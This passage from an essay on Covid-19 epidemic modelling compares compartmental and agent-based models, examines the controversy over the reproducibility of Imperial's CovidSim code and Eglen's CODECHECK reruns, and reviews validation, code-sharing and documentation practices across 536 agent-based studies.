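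They think compartmental models describe well how an epidemic moves through a population, but don't explain what the people in it do. A fall in β shows that transmission slowed, but not who did what. Agent-based models represent what individuals do, but are opaque in the way described above.

For choosing interventions, Iranzo and Pérez-González recommend compartmental models when a measure applies to large groups, and agent-based models when it applies to particular people. They also want models to capture people's unplanned reactions. Quarantining the sick may make their neighbours more careful, and closing bars for months may lead to crowded private parties. They overstate the limits of compartmental models when they write that these have no place for such reactions, since Rahmandad and colleagues added growing caution to an SEIR model with a single term. Agent-based models also include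 reactions such as private parties only if the modeller writes a rule for them.

They conclude that the better kind of model depends on the available data and what the policymaker wants to know.

### Is a realistic mechanism a tested one?

*Agent-based modeling for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic prediction and intervention assessment* makes a bolder case for agent-based models, using the example of AceMod, the simulation of 24 million Australians. AceMod's builders based their assumptions on empirical findings and calibrated the model against known quantities. The paper argues that AceMod therefore represents social contact and the spread of the virus accurately enough, and that the best models of this kind are "models of actual mechanisms". If so, they provide evidence both of how a measure works and that it makes a difference. The second kind of evidence normally comes from trials or from comparing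 places with and without the measure.

The objection is that an experiment on a simulation shows only what makes a difference in the simulation. The result applies to Australia only if Australians catch the virus the same way the agents do. A good fit is weak evidence of that because, as Iranzo and Pérez-González note, several combinations of parameter values may produce the observed output.

Suppose infections fall by 30% after a city closes its schools. In one team's simulation, the whole fall comes from pupils no longer meeting in class. In another team's, a third comes from the pupils and the rest from parents who stayed at home to look after them. Both simulations have realistic families and schools, and both match the data. But if the city reopens its schools while parents keep working from home, the first simulation will predict that infections return to their old level, and the second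 will predict that most of the reduction lasts.

Compartmental models have the same problem, as Gozzi and colleagues' conflicting estimates of R0 for Santiago showed. But readers are more likely to mistake a simulation full of families and classrooms for a description of a real city than they are to make that mistake with βSI/N. The remedy is to test the mechanism itself, for instance by comparing the simulated parents' contacts with those that real parents report in a survey. AceMod is also a questionable example of good practice, since it was among the models that Squazzoni and colleagues had criticised.

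Douven, in *Pandemics and Flexible Lockdowns*, defends agent-based models against philosophers who say that they oversimplify behaviour, depend too much on their assumptions and are hard to test. He argues that they played an important role in fighting the pandemic. That shows they were influential, but governments can rely on a wrong model too. More usefully, he published a small agent-based model that readers can run and change. It represents a village as a network of 1,000 households, shops and other places, and agents visit one place a day unless they decide to stay at home. The chance of staying at home is the main setting, so readers can see what a lockdown does without learning hundreds of parameters.

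### The dispute over CovidSim's code

When Report 9 came out in March 2020, nobody outside Imperial could inspect the program behind it. The group had adapted the program from its earlier models, and it ran to about 15,000 lines of code, mostly in C. Programmers including the video game developer John Carmack helped clean it up. Imperial released the new version that spring but never released the version that had produced the report.

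*Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), published under a pseudonym on 6 May, claimed that the program could give very different results from identical settings. Ten days later the Telegraph quoted experts who called the code "totally unreliable" and "a buggy mess". David Davis, a member of Parliament, questioned what he called "secret and potentially flawed calculations". Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, lists further complaints in a post for Communications of the ACM. The code had few comments and contained assumptions that readers had to work out for themselves. The report had not been peer-reviewed either.

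The complaint about identical settings is the most serious. Two runs with the same settings and the same random seed should produce exactly the same epidemic. Researchers in Edinburgh found that CovidSim failed this test. It gave quite different results depending on whether it built its network of contacts afresh or loaded it from a file saved by an earlier run. The developers fixed the bug, but also replied that the model was random and that users should average many runs with different seeds.

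That reply is partly right. A bug that only changes which random numbers the program draws produces a different but equally valid random epidemic, and once millions of people are infected, chance has little effect on total deaths. But programmers rely on repeatable runs to find other bugs. If the output changes after they tidy up the code, they need to know whether they broke something or only changed the order of the random numbers. Imperial also hadn't followed the advice to average many runs, since each result in Report 9 came from a single run.

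### What CODECHECK showed

At the end of May, Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reported that he had reproduced the results of Report 9. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a project whose volunteers rerun the programs behind scientific papers. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, describe 25 such checks. For the Report 9 check, Eglen ran the released version of CovidSim on his department's high-performance computer.

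He made two comparisons, which news reports tended to merge. His output was identical to Neil Ferguson's from the same released version, but differed slightly from the figures in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences: the new version always produces the same output from the same seed, it used slightly different population data, and each new figure was an average of ten runs.

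A 5% difference would be about 25,000 of the 510,000 deaths projected for Great Britain without any measures, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the fatality rate. The check therefore refutes the charge that Report 9's results were an accident of unreliable code. Carmack also thought the program had done better in automated tests than much modern code, and that its bugs were mostly in parts nobody was using.

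However, the check doesn't show that the results were true. Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge and Chawla's Nature article, *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (2020), both pointed out. If Ferguson's team had typed in a fatality rate of 9% instead of 0.9%, Eglen would have reproduced about five million deaths just as exactly. The results he did reproduce were based on an R0 that Rice and colleagues later found was probably too low for Britain.

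Another Imperial model estimated how much lockdowns and other measures had reduced transmission in Europe, without simulating individuals. In June 2020 Eglen reproduced its main findings and described doing so as straightforward in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (2020). But according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*, researchers from Lund and elsewhere then argued in Nature that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions.

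A compartmental model isn't always quick to reproduce, either. Eglen had checked Davies and colleagues' model of the UK in April, and *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008* (2020) records that the check took several days but was otherwise mostly straightforward. The team's code was available to an outsider within about a week of their preprint, weeks before Imperial released CovidSim.

Getting the same result from a different model is a stronger test than rerunning the original program, which repeats any mistakes in it. Chattoe-Brown, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models*, did this for the London model by rebuilding it with agents. The SIR calculation in the second section is a partial test of this kind for Report 9. It gives nearly the same number of deaths without using any of Imperial's code, so a programming error can hardly explain the figure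 of 510,000 deaths.

Horner and Symons compared CovidSim with the standards that engineers use for safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, and found that it fell short. They want funders to require similar standards for epidemic models that guide policy. Wooldridge reports Ferguson's defence that there was no time for this in March 2020. The lack of time was a good reason not to delay the report, but the program dated from the mid-2000s, and Imperial could have documented and tested it before the pandemic. Wooldridge suggests that countries build and openly test a national pandemic model before they need one.

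### 536 studies

In *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026), Von Hoene and colleagues reviewed 536 agent-based studies of Covid-19 published between 2020 and 2023. Only nine aimed to forecast the epidemic in real time, while 294 examined policies or people's behaviour. Two thirds claimed that their results could be useful for policy, and the table compares these with the rest.

| | All 536 | 354 claiming policy use | 182 others |
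|---|---|---|---|
| Shared their code | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| Built on an existing model | 36% | 34% | 42% |
| Involved officials or other users | 14% | 17% | 7% |
| Described validation | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Studies meant to influence policy were more likely to describe validation but slightly less likely to share their code. Only 12 of the 536 studies described a full evaluation framework, which would include checking that the program works as intended, calibrating the model, testing how sensitive it is to its inputs, and validating it.

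Even the 35% may be too high. Von Hoene and colleagues counted what each study reported, and the common approaches included comparing a model's output with observed data or with another model. Some of these comparisons may have reused the data that calibrated the model. The two reviewers of each study also agreed on only 74% of their entries on average, and a senior colleague settled the differences.

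Von Hoene and colleagues did not review any compartmental studies, so their figures do not show that agent-based models are less open than compartmental ones. They cite a survey by Zavalis and Ioannidis, which found that only 25% of infectious disease models of all kinds published in 2021 came with shared code. Agent-based modellers may therefore be more open than average, though the two reviews covered different papers. The review by Von Hoene and colleagues also leaves out Report 9, because it includes only journal and conference articles, the earliest from 20 May 2020.

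The share of studies that described validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023. Code sharing stayed between 36% and 46% over the same period.

### Documentation, shared software and modules

The equations of an SIR model describe it almost completely. An agent-based model needs a written account, and the best known standard for one is ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details). Modellers use its fixed headings to describe the model's purpose, its agents, the order of events in each time step, the starting values and every rule.

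The order of events can change a model's results. Covasim updates everyone's health before it simulates transmission, so an agent who becomes infectious today can infect somebody today. Reversing the order could delay each round of infections by a day. If a round takes six days instead of five, there are ten rounds in 60 days instead of twelve. With each case infecting 2.4 others, the early epidemic would be about a sixth as large after 60 days, unless the modeller recalibrated.

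Of the 536 studies, 31 used ODD and five used another standard, and the share stayed below 9% every year. Von Hoene and colleagues suggest that modellers lacked time, money or awareness of the standards, and note that journals seldom require them.

Modellers have taken up shared software more readily. Thirty of the studies used Covasim, which has open code and extensive documentation. *OpenABM-Covid19*, the Oxford model used to study contact tracing apps, also has open code, along with formal tests and interfaces for Python and R. When many people use the same program, they are more likely to find its bugs, but they also share its assumptions. If ten teams use Covasim with its default 5% daily risk of infection at home and reach the same conclusion about household quarantine, those are not ten independent results.

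In *Agent-Based Models (Part 5)* (2024), the mathematician John Baez complains that many agent-based models are large, monolithic programs that only their creators understand. He wants modellers to assemble them from small parts, such as one for the course of the disease and one for the contact network, which other researchers can test and replace separately. A critic who doubted the household part could then swap it for another and see whether the results changed. Modular programs make assumptions easier to read and test, but the results remain hard to explain because the parts still affect one another when the simulation runs.
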